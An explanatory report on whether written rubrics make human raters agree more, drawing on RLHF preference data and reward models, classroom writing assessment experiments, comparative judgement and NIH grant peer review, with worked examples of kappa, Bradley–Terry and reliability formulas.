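# Explicit rubrics and holistic preference ratings in human feedback data: do written criteria make raters more reliable?

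## What raters are asked to do and how their agreement is measured

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to judge answers, then train the models to produce more of what those people rated highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In this report, a rater is anyone who judges a piece of work or a model's output. Raters are called markers in schools, reviewers at journals, and annotators or labellers at AI companies.

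Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, even when they are competent. An obvious remedy is to have everyone score against the same written standard. Does that make raters agree more when they start from different ideas of good work, and if so, what is the agreement worth? Teachers, journal editors and physicians faced these questions long before AI developers did. Some vocabulary and a little arithmetic make their evidence easier to understand.

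### From a judgement to a reward

Developers usually collect human feedback as comparisons between outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the developers trained a model to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the developers used all of them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the first model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that its answers would score higher. Humans rated nothing in this last step, so the raters' preferences influenced it only through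 the reward model's scores.

The bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952 that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters split evenly over a pair, the best fit is a gap of zero, whatever the reason for the split. Ten careful raters who apply two opposed standards can therefore produce the same data as ten raters who choose at random.

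Developers also discard some of what raters tell them. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the developers kept only which answer the rater preferred when training the reward model.

Another route uses rubric scores as the reward directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attach a list of yes/no criteria to each request and compute

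reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

Their default weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Suppose a request has one of each, and an answer meets the essential and optional criteria but misses the important one. Its score is 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65.

Scoring with a rubric can involve humans very little. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria and another model check answers against them. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run in which experts had curated the criteria, about seven per request, but a model still did the scoring. The mean score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the training data and then slipped back. When a model does the scoring, people can still disagree earlier in the process, over what the criteria should be and how much each one should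 count.

### Overall verdicts and criteria, single items and pairs

A holistic judgement is one overall verdict on quality, in which the rater decides how to weigh different considerations. A preference rating is a holistic judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with weights and descriptions of each level of performance. Some education researchers require the level descriptions and call a bare list of yes/no items a checklist. AI developers mostly don't require them, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats them as optional. Analytic scoring means scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores by a rule, such as the weighted sum above.

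A rater can give an overall verdict or judge separate criteria, and in either case can look at one item at a time or at several side by side. People often treat these two choices as one when they contrast rubrics with preferences.

| | One item at a time | Two or more items side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict** | Holistic score: "How good is this answer, from 1 to 7?" | Preference rating: "Which answer is better?" |
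| **Separate criteria** | Analytic scoring: "How accurate is this answer? How brief?" | Preferences by criterion: "Which answer is more accurate? Which is briefer?" |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used three of these cells. Its raters gave preference ratings between pairs of summaries, which were used to train the reward model. Separately, raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy and coverage, and also on overall quality. The bottom right cell is rarer, but Shan and Shao list a training method, OpenRS, that builds its feedback from preferences on individual criteria. Comparative judgement, an assessment method that turns many paired choices into a scale, belongs at the top right.

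A study can change both dimensions of the table at once. If researchers compare rubric scores on single answers with preference ratings on pairs and find the preferences more consistent, the pairing alone might explain the result. For example, a strict rater might give two essays 3 and 4 while a lenient one gives them 5 and 6. Their scores differ on both essays, but they agree that the second is better. Pairing removes this difference in leniency with or without written criteria.

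Some rating tasks combine written criteria with an overall judgment. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters compared summaries using six named dimensions, ordered from "essence" to "style", and were told to give more weight to those near the top. They were also told that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", so they still had to reach an overall verdict themselves. Gunjal and colleagues used a language model as the judge and compared overall scores, given with the rubric in view, with a fixed weighted sum over criteria from the same source. On a set of medical questions, models trained on the overall scores reached 0.319, and those trained on the weighted sum reached 0.298. This result is about trained models and isn't direct evidence of whether human raters agree, but it does suggest that the rule for combining criteria deserves as much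 attention as the criteria.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. This share includes matches that happen by chance, so two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will match half the time.

Kappa is a family of measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the common form as

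kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would predict. If two raters agree on 73% of items and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, their agreement is 23 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.46. If chance would produce 67% agreement, theirs is only 6 points above chance out of a possible 33, and kappa is 0.18. A chance rate of 67% is not unusual, as it arises when each rater says yes to about 79% of items (0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.21 ≈ 0.67).

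Raters in the summarisation project agreed with one another on 73% of the comparisons in its main evaluations, and OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors came within half a point of that. With two options per comparison, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is a bit over 0.45. Chance agreement is lower when there are more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), random guessing would have given 25% agreement, and the researchers matched their hired raters on 46% of summarisation items, which gives a kappa of 0.28.

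Kappa is hard to interpret when one verdict is rare, and rubrics usually include some rare verdicts. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had 46 paid contractors grade search results with four questions of increasing strictness. The raters never stated a preference outright; the researchers computed from the grades which of two lists of results each rater favoured. Pairs of raters agreed on 72.1% of these preferences, which gave a kappa of 0.421. The strictest question was whether a document fully resolved the searcher's need, and raters answered yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for that question was almost the same, at 0.411, but the kappa formula implies that raters agreed on about 88% of the answers. Kappa was no higher because nearly every answer was no, which put chance agreement at around 79%.

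Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, was 0.846 on the same answers. For yes/no questions, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers. Here that is 21%, compared with 79% under kappa. Neither figure is right in the sense people usually want, because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, nobody observes chance agreement independently. It follows from an assumption about how raters would assign labels, and kappa and AC1 use different assumptions.

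A rubric with many rarely met criteria can score well on percentage agreement and poorly on kappa, because when nearly every answer is no, a small share of disagreements lowers kappa a lot. When comparing formats, it therefore helps to look at the raw agreement, the coefficient and the share of yes answers together. It also helps to look at the confidence interval. Schmidt and colleagues' 0.421, from 311 comparisons with three raters each, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.335 to 0.505, so a 0.05 rise in kappa in a small study is probably weak evidence that the rubric improved agreement.

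Researchers also use a few measures related to kappa. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters and missing ratings. The intraclass correlation, for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between the items. Researchers label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

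### Reliability and validity

All of these coefficients measure inter-rater reliability, the degree to which different raters give the same work the same verdict. Raters can agree closely even when their scores have low validity, meaning that the scores don't measure the quality they are meant to measure.

If an answer's score depends mostly on who read it, the score can't track the answer's quality very closely. Combining several raters' judgements can make up for much of the noise in individual ratings. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, single grades had a low alpha of 0.571, but the panels' mean grades had a reliability of 0.802. In the summarisation project, using the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The project usually collected only one verdict per comparison, however, so that it could cover more comparisons.

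Reliable ratings can still measure the wrong thing. Raters told to score answers by word count would agree almost perfectly, but word count is a poor measure of quality. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that raters can agree while all misreading a concept in the same way, and that averaging their ratings does not remove an error they all share. One of the ten researchers interviewed for the paper described how her team coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. They found it hard to decide whether an interrupted exchange counted once or three times, so they switched to larger blocks of text, expecting agreement to rise. They could then no longer count how often a lawyer repeated an insinuation, though the repetition was part of the harm.

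Agreement can also rise because of how raters are selected. The summarisation researchers kept raters who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers themselves, and they let the lowest performers go. This removes careless raters, but it may also remove careful ones with a different quality norm, meaning a rater's own standard of good work, including how much each consideration counts. When the researchers tried dropping the data of raters with poorer agreement, the reward model did not improve.

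The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Calibration, training in which raters score shared examples and talk through their differences, relies on this effect. The higher agreement is similarly ambiguous, because discussion may have revealed errors that one researcher had missed, or the more stubborn researcher may have prevailed.

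### Why raters disagree

Raters can disagree because they notice different things, interpret a criterion differently, weigh the criteria differently, or sometimes put in too little effort. Written criteria plausibly affect each of these causes differently.

Two raters with the same standards can still disagree if only one of them notices a false date in an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of split verdicts on chatbot answers, includes hard-to-detect errors among the causes. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read pairs of answers and found that they went back to the answer they chose more than to the one they rejected. They may have been confirming the chosen answer's strengths more than checking the other's faults. However, reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement in that dataset, so this is only weak evidence that raters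 disagree because they miss errors. A rubric that lists factual errors directs every rater to look for them, but it might also draw attention away from whatever it omits.

Raters can notice the same thing and still interpret the criterion differently. The accuracy scale in the summarisation project gave a 4 to a summary with at least one "substantial" claim that was not in the original post, and a 5 to a summary with any unsupported claim, however small. The scale is carefully worded, but each rater still has to decide what is substantial. More examples and sharper level descriptions can reduce this disagreement, though I'd be surprised if they eliminated it.

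Raters' norms of quality affect how they weigh the criteria. One rater may accept a long answer if every sentence is correct, and another may not. Developers can set the weights by instruction, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Its raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same rater could correctly prefer one answer in the first task and a different one in the second. Without such instructions, raters may not know how they weigh the criteria. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) compared how much staff in a British university department said each criterion should count with how much it did count, as estimated from 3,436 holistically marked exam answers, and found that the two rankings differed at the top.

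Lapses are probably a common source of disagreement. James describes how flat pay per item rewards speed and how long sessions without breaks make ratings more erratic. But time pressure can also inflate agreement, because two hurried raters who both pick the longer answer will match.

Other researchers classify disagreement differently. Harvey and colleagues use five categories. Three of them, "error", "ambiguity" and "subjectivity", correspond roughly to lapses, reading and weighing. The other two are "impossibility", where the item lacks the information a rater would need, and "identity", where the wrong kind of rater did the work, such as a language model instead of a human. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation from random variation. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly separates signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience,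 from noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines.

Giving raters the same item again some weeks later is an inexpensive way to help find out why they disagree. A rater who reverses the verdict was probably guessing or tired, while one who repeats it and still differs from a colleague more likely has a different standard. Researchers rarely repeat ratings this way. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a test.

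When raters weigh criteria differently, a rubric can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. For example, two raters read answers A and B, notice the same things and interpret the criteria the same way. Both give A 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, and B 0.6 for accuracy and 0.8 for brevity. They differ only in how much they care about each criterion.

| Weights (accuracy / brevity) | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
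|---|---|---|---|
| First rater's own: 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | A |
| Second rater's own: 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.72 | B |
| Imposed on both: 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

The two raters disagree when they give a preference rating. If they score each criterion instead, and the scores are combined with equal weights, both raters' scores favour B. Agreement on this pair rises from zero to perfect, even though the first rater still prefers A.

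A wins when the weight on accuracy is above 0.625, and B wins when it is lower. If the developer had chosen weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, both raters' scores would have put A ahead, by 0.72 to 0.66. Agreement would still have been perfect, but the second rater would have been overruled instead of the first. Since agreement is the same in both cases, it can't show which weights are right. That choice needs another basis, such as what users need. The result also depends on whether the raters accept the weights. A first rater who thinks equal weights are silly can lower B's brevity score from 0.8 to 0.5, which puts A ahead again, by 0.60 to 0.55.

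## Marking student writing with rubrics, overall grades and paired comparisons

In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) describe a 1961 study in which Diederich and colleagues had 53 people from different professions grade 300 texts without giving them any criteria. Grades correlated at 0.41 on average among the English teachers and 0.22 among the business executives, and every text received at least five different grades. The raters fell into five types, depending on whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

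These raters had different quality norms. A rubric could make all of them look at all five things and fix how much each one counts. Education researchers have spent decades checking whether rubrics raise agreement, but they have less often checked why.

### What the reviews found

Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The use of scoring rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable. Gains were most likely when raters scored each criterion separately, when the criteria were specific to the task, and when raters had examples of marked work, training, or both. But Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, point out that most of the assessments in the review still fell below the threshold for acceptable reliability.

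*A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) covered 20 studies and gave 70% agreement as the typical minimum. Some studies met it, including one at a Canadian university where professors and students scored the students' portfolios with the same rubric and agreed 75% of the time on average. Others fell well short. In a study of information literacy, 25 raters in groups of five scored 75 pieces of student work and reached a kappa of 0.41, when the acceptable level was 0.70. The share of studies that met the minimum would be weak evidence of how reliable rubrics are, because more than half of the research lacked robust methods and most of the researchers were studying their own classrooms.

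Brookhart and Chen (2015), in *The quality and effectiveness of descriptive rubrics*, were more optimistic. They held that rubrics can produce reliable scores if the criteria and level descriptions are clear and focused and the raters are adequately trained.

The most striking evidence for training raters in Reddy and Andrade's review comes from an exam in which medical graduates wrote notes about patients. In a pilot, disagreement between raters accounted for 76% of the variance in scores. After the examiners doubled the length of training, the figure fell to 12%. Training may not explain the whole drop, because nobody assigned raters at random to long or short training, and the examiners were changing the rubric around the same time.

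Reddy and Andrade also describe a rubric written at one university and adopted by another. Raters at both universities used it to score the same literature reviews, but those at the second applied a different standard and consistently gave higher scores. The first university had written the rubric for students who were finishing their theses, while the second was using it for students who had just begun, so its raters may have made allowances for beginners.

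A more basic limitation of many reliability studies is that nobody marked the work without the rubric. In *Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement of Rubrics for Assessment of Scientific Writing*, Ekvall Hansson, Svensson and colleagues (2014) had three teachers score 37 medical master's theses on ten items. The intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.76, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.87, and the teachers agreed on 90% of pass/fail decisions. These are good results, but all three teachers helped to run the course, so they may have shared a standard before they used the rubric. The 90% would also be less impressive if nearly every thesis passed.

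### Experiments on analytic and holistic grading

Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to one of two ways of grading the same four 12-year-old pupils, who were learning English. Each pupil had written four short texts. Thirteen teachers received the texts in four batches over a semester, graded each text, and then gave each pupil an overall grade. The other eleven received all the texts at once and gave each pupil only an overall grade.

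| | Graded each text first | Overall grade only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on final grade | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| Kappa | 0.602 | 0.405 |
| Agreement within one grade | 94% | 90% |
| Rank correlation | 0.973 | 0.943 |

The first group was "analytic" in the unusual sense that its teachers split up the pupil's work by assignment, not by criterion. Both groups graded against the same official criteria, so the experiment can't show what written criteria add.

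Even teachers who gave only overall grades put the four pupils in nearly the same order and mentioned much the same strengths and weaknesses when they justified their grades. They disagreed mostly about which grade work of that quality deserved. Jönsson and Balan suggest that teachers may weight the criteria differently. That's possible, but differences in strictness alone would produce the same pattern.

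The sample is very small, and four pupils of clearly different ability are easy to put in order. The significance test is also too generous. It treats every pair of teachers as a separate observation, although each teacher belongs to many pairs. (The paper counts 91 pairs in the first group, but 13 teachers form only 78.)

A larger experiment, *Analytic or holistic?* (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021), randomly assigned 74 teachers of English or mathematics to the same two approaches and found a similar result. Teachers who graded assignment by assignment agreed more with each other than the holistic graders did. The difference was statistically significant in English and weaker in mathematics. But the teachers who graded by assignment were much more likely to justify a final grade by pointing to grade levels without naming any criterion, while the holistic graders referred to criteria more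 often.

This is easier to explain if the teachers were roughly averaging the grades they had already given than if agreement came from a better shared understanding of the criteria. An average of four grades contains less random error than a single judgment, so averaging would raise agreement even without better understanding.

Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, came closer to testing separate criteria. They collected short persuasive and informative texts from 1,365 German pupils in Grade 8 and randomly assigned 14 raters to two groups of seven. One group marked each text on 14 yes/no criteria, such as grammar, coherence and whether the main arguments were present. The other gave each text an overall score on a five-level scale, then a single score each for content, style and language correctness on four-level scales. Each rater had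 about 80 hours of training, including long discussions of texts on which raters disagreed. For each of the seven tasks, two raters from the same group scored between 180 and 210 texts.

| Reliability (median across tasks) | Score for the whole text | Single yes/no criteria | Sum of the yes/no criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Content | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Style or structure | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
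| Language | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The middle column gives kappas and the other two give intraclass correlations. The two measures are comparable for yes/no items. Scores on a single criterion were much less reliable than a single overall score. Raters agreed so poorly on vocabulary that the researchers dropped that criterion from their later analyses. The sum of all 14 criteria was about as reliable as the overall score, because errors on individual criteria partly cancel out.

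After two weeks' worth of training, a total based on fourteen separate decisions was about as reliable as a single overall grade, so either method will do when only a total is needed. But the verdicts on individual criteria, which are needed to tell a pupil what to fix, for example, had a kappa of only around 0.46.

The figure of 0.46 falls far short of the 0.70 in Reddy and Andrade's review, but Schipolowski and Böhme treat 0.40 to 0.50 as the minimum for a useful criterion. Using percentage agreement would reverse the ranking of the two methods. Raters agreed exactly on 83% of the yes/no decisions and 57% of the overall scores, so only the criteria would pass a 70% threshold. This is mostly because it's easier to match on two options than on five. When the researchers counted scores one level apart as agreement, the overall scale reached 97%.

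Both groups of raters had a detailed written standard, but only one group had to score its parts separately. The overall scale described each level in terms of content, style and correctness, and raters had sample texts for every level. The comparison is therefore not a test of rubrics against gut feeling.

### Rating against example texts

Examples can guide raters in some of the ways that people expect criteria to. In benchmark rating, raters compare each new text with a few sample texts whose positions on a scale are already fixed. Bouwer and colleagues compared this method with two common alternatives, using letters that Dutch primary pupils had written to a company about a problem with a promotion.

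Their 36 raters were university students with no training in the task. The researchers randomly assigned them to three methods:

- Eleven gave an overall score from 1 to 10, with five criteria in mind and no instructions on weighing them.
- Thirteen used a checklist of 15 yes/no items.
- Twelve used a scale with an average of 100 and sample letters at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, each with a note on why it belonged there.

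Each rater saw one of two sets of 34 letters. The reliability of a single rater for the two sets was 0.48 and 0.60 with overall scores, 0.64 and 0.54 with the checklist, and 0.64 and 0.48 with the benchmarks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This apparent null result is based on Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient that ignores differences in strictness. Alpha can be perfect even if one rater gives every letter two points less than another. Bouwer and colleagues also broke down the total variation in scores and found large differences between the methods.

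| Share of variation in scores due to | Overall score | Benchmarks | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between pupils | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| Differences in raters' strictness | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Pupils doing better on one task than the other | 10% | 18% | 27% |

The rest came from the difficulty of the tasks and from other disagreement and error. When raters gave overall scores, their strictness affected the scores more than the pupils' ability did. Both the checklist and the sample letters removed most of the effect of strictness. The raters who gave overall scores also had written criteria, but they had no guide to what a 6 looked like. This fits the Swedish result, in which teachers agreed on the order of the pupils but differed on the grades.

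Some checklist items were tied closely to the assignment, such as whether the pupil mentioned the eight points already collected, and checklist scores depended heavily on which letter the pupil was writing. Jonsson and Svingby found rubrics more reliable when, among other conditions, their criteria were task-specific, but Bouwer and colleagues' data suggest that such criteria may also make a score less informative about how well the pupil writes in general. Bouwer and colleagues estimated that a generalisable result would require at least four tasks and two raters with benchmarks, or four tasks and three raters with either of the other methods.

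Sample texts seem to transfer fairly well to other writing tasks. In a second study, ten raters with 15 minutes of training used the benchmarks to score letters about a different topic, and the reliability of their pooled scores stayed at 0.90 or above. It fell to 0.87 and 0.84 for letters in a different genre, but raters always scored that genre last, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

### How comparative judgement works

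Comparative judgement removes the effect of rater strictness more directly, because raters never give a score. Each rater sees a series of essay pairs and chooses the better essay in each. Software distributes the pairs so that each essay is compared with many others by many raters. A statistical model then uses all the choices to place the essays on one scale.

The model is usually Bradley–Terry, the same one that developers use for reward models, with an essay's quality in place of an answer's reward. If essays A and B have qualities a and b, and a rater chooses A with probability P, the formula rearranges to

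a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The difference in quality is the natural logarithm of the odds.

Suppose raters compare three essays, A, B and C, 15 times per pair. A beats B 10 times and B beats C 10 times, so the odds are 2 to 1 in both cases. A beats C 12 times, so the odds are 4 to 1. Since ln 2 is 0.69 and ln 4 is 1.39, the model fits perfectly if A scores 0.69, B scores 0 and C scores −0.69. Real choices rarely fit exactly, so the software calculates the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

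The usual measure of reliability compares the spread of the scores with their uncertainty:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores.

Here the variance is 0.32 and the average squared standard error is about 0.074, so reliability is about 0.77. Even with this fairly high reliability, two raters comparing the same pair would often disagree. For A and B, each rater picks A with a probability of 2/3, so they agree 56% of the time. For A and C, they agree 68% of the time. The average over the three pairs is 60%, which gives a kappa of only 0.19.

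If the number of comparisons doubles and the proportions stay the same, the squared errors halve and reliability rises to 0.88, but two raters still agree 60% of the time.

This is why a reliability of 0.88 from comparative judgement can't be set beside a kappa of 0.46 between two markers with a rubric. The first describes a scale built from many judgements and the second describes one judgement against another. Rubric scores also become more reliable when people pool them. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the effect of averaging k raters:

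pooled reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater. In Bouwer and colleagues' study, the least reliable overall scores had a single-rater reliability of 0.48. Averaging four raters raised it to 0.79, although nobody had changed the instructions. Across all three methods, pooled reliabilities ran from 0.79 to 0.93 and single-rater ones from 0.48 to 0.64.

In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert and colleagues (2019) used 49 assessments to estimate how many comparisons the method needs. A reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Because each comparison covers two pieces, comparing each of 100 essays 12 times takes 600 decisions, while two raters scoring every essay with a rubric make 200.

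A fairer test also adjusts the rubric scores statistically. Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, compared the two methods on essays by people learning English, with both novice and experienced raters. MFRM, or many-facet Rasch modelling, adjusts rubric scores for how strict each rater is. They found that comparative judgement could be as reliable as rubric rating and potentially more practical, though not suitable for every purpose. Similar reliability is roughly what one would expect if much of comparative judgement's advantage comes from pooling judgements and removing differences in rater strictness.

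High pooled reliability also doesn't show that the raters share the same standards. As with reward models, the win counts can't distinguish careless errors from a standard firmly held by a minority of raters, so the third of choices that favoured B over A could reflect either. A reliability of 0.77 means that another panel from the same population would probably produce a similar scale, but a panel from a different population might rank the writing differently.

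### Can a list of criteria capture overall quality?

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, asks whether scores built from criteria set in advance can measure the right thing at all. This question is separate from the one discussed so far, which is whether raters agree.

Sadler starts with cases many markers will recognise, in which an essay does well on every criterion but is mediocre as a whole, or is excellent but gets a middling score on the rubric. Sadler thinks adding the missing criterion won't solve this, because any list is a selection from a very large pool of possible criteria, and nobody can know before reading a piece which ones will matter for it. Criteria also overlap and interact. For example, it's hard to judge how clear an argument is without also judging how good it is.

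The usual way of combining scores, a weighted sum, makes this worse because a strength adds the same amount to the total whatever the work's other qualities. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.2 for accuracy and 1.0 for brevity gets 0.6 overall, the same as one that scores 0.6 on both. A sensible marker might call the first answer worthless because it is concise but false.

Defenders of rubrics reasonably reply that vague or narrow criteria are faults of particular rubrics, and that teachers can write better ones by first looking at samples of strong and weak work. Raters also don't have to add up scores for each criterion. They can read the criteria and still give one overall rating, as they did with the German five-level scale. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examine the critics' claims and the evidence behind them,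 and note that empirical support for rubrics has grown steadily alongside the criticism.

The school experiments also provide some support for defenders of written criteria. If criteria missed most of what matters, checklist totals should diverge from overall scores. Schipolowski and Böhme concluded that their two scoring systems measured the same underlying ability. In Bouwer and colleagues' study, checklist totals and overall scores correlated at 0.97 for one set of letters and 0.86 for the other, after correction for unreliability.

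This answers Sadler only in part. The German pupils wrote about 76 to 100 words per task, which leaves little room for the unconventional brilliance that concerns him. The correlation across many texts can also be high even if a few are badly misjudged, and Sadler is concerned with such exceptions. His argument is probably weakest for short, routine writing and strongest for long or unusual work.

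Theses are closer to the second kind. *Same grade for different reasons, different grades for the same reason?* is a 2024 interview study of ten examiners of undergraduate theses. It starts from the widely acknowledged finding that shared criteria do not make the assessment of such complex work consistent, and attributes this to how examiners understand the rubric and what they think a good thesis is. The three Swedish teachers who agreed well on medical theses are only a partial counterexample, because they ran the course together. A rubric may work best when it reminds examiners of a standard they already share.

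### Halo effects

Scoring criteria separately is supposed to produce separate information, but a rater's overall impression can influence each score, which is called a halo effect. For instance, a rater who loves an essay's style may also mark its structure generously.

Bouwer and colleagues cite research by Lumley, who had raters think aloud while they used detailed rubrics. The raters interpreted the criteria differently. They also tended to use their overall impression to score separate features, especially ideas and structure, so their analytic scores partly repeated a single holistic judgement.

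Halo effects can raise or lower agreement between raters. If two raters both like an essay, the halo will make their scores match on criteria that neither has examined closely. If they disagree about the essay because one cares about style and the other about ideas, the disagreement can spread to criteria they would otherwise have marked the same. High agreement on a criterion is therefore weak evidence that raters have judged it.

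To limit halo effects, Schipolowski and Böhme had the raters who used the scales for whole texts score overall impression, content, style and language in separate rounds, with the texts in a new random order each time. In the four tasks for which the researchers report correlations, overall impression still correlated with content at 0.94 to 0.98 after correction for measurement error, but its correlation with language correctness was only 0.65 to 0.76. The high correlation with content doesn't prove that there was a halo effect, because pupils who have good ideas may also express them well. The lower correlation with language correctness suggests that raters could keep spelling and grammar at least somewhat separate from the rest.

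Criterion scores can still be useful despite the risk of halo effects. *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (2025) analysed 6,300 judgements by 315 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland for both accuracy and halo effects. The trainees were mostly moderately to strongly accurate in ranking texts, both on separate criteria and on overall quality.

Some raters may also adjust their scores on purpose. In *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, Moons and Vandervieren identify conflict between the marking scheme and the assessor's overall view of an answer as one of the main reasons mathematics grades vary. An assessor who thinks an answer deserves 7 out of 10 but gets a 5 from the scheme can go back and look for two more points. In their checkbox system, assessors tick feedback items with preset marks, and the study compares showing the resulting grade with hiding it. Hiding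 the grade makes it harder to work backwards from a preferred total, but it can't stop an early impression from influencing which boxes the assessor ticks.

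## Peer review of grants and papers under shared criteria

Scientists who review one another's work seem more likely to agree than teachers from different schools, because they have similar training, read the same journals and often work from the same written criteria. If they share settled norms of quality, two reviewers of the same proposal should usually give it similar scores.

### Grant reviewers with the same instructions

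The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest funder of biomedical research, asks reviewers to score each grant application on five criteria: significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment. Reviewers also score its overall impact, which is a holistic judgement rather than a sum of the other scores. Scores run from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and each number has its own adjective. The NIH deliberately leaves reviewers to use their expertise to decide how "exceptional" differs from "outstanding".

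In 2018, Pier and colleagues published a replication of this process in which 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree on the scores or on the strengths and weaknesses they described in their written critiques. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) estimate the reliability of a single rating at 0 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14), based on 83 ratings.

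In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), however, Pier says that individual reviewers were "internally very consistent" but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. One reviewer might list three weaknesses and give a 2, while another lists three and gives a 5. This suggests that some reviewers were stricter or weighed problems differently, but a count doesn't measure severity, so the second reviewer may have found more serious weaknesses.

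A larger experiment also found low agreement. For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists score 48 proposals, with about 26 reviews per proposal. They estimated that the average overall score from three reviewers, the usual number, has a reliability of about 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, both figures imply a reliability of roughly 0.08 for one reviewer.

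Reliability varied by criterion. Three reviewers reached a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35 on the quality of the investigator, but it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5 on significance. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting publications and past grants. Counting makes it easier for reviewers to agree, but their ratings may still not be valid.

### How a narrow range of quality lowers reliability

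All of the applications in both experiments eventually won funding, though the NIH had turned some of them down at first. This matters because reliability depends on how much the proposals differ:

reliability = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance from disagreement and error).

If the proposals are nearly equal in quality, the numerator of the reliability ratio is close to zero, and so is reliability. Even reviewers who could easily tell good proposals from bad ones would then appear unreliable.

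Erosheva and colleagues analysed a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from the whole range of submissions. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer's score and 0.61 for the average of three. They found similar figures, 0.37 and 0.64, for 72 applications scored through the American Institute of Biological Sciences.

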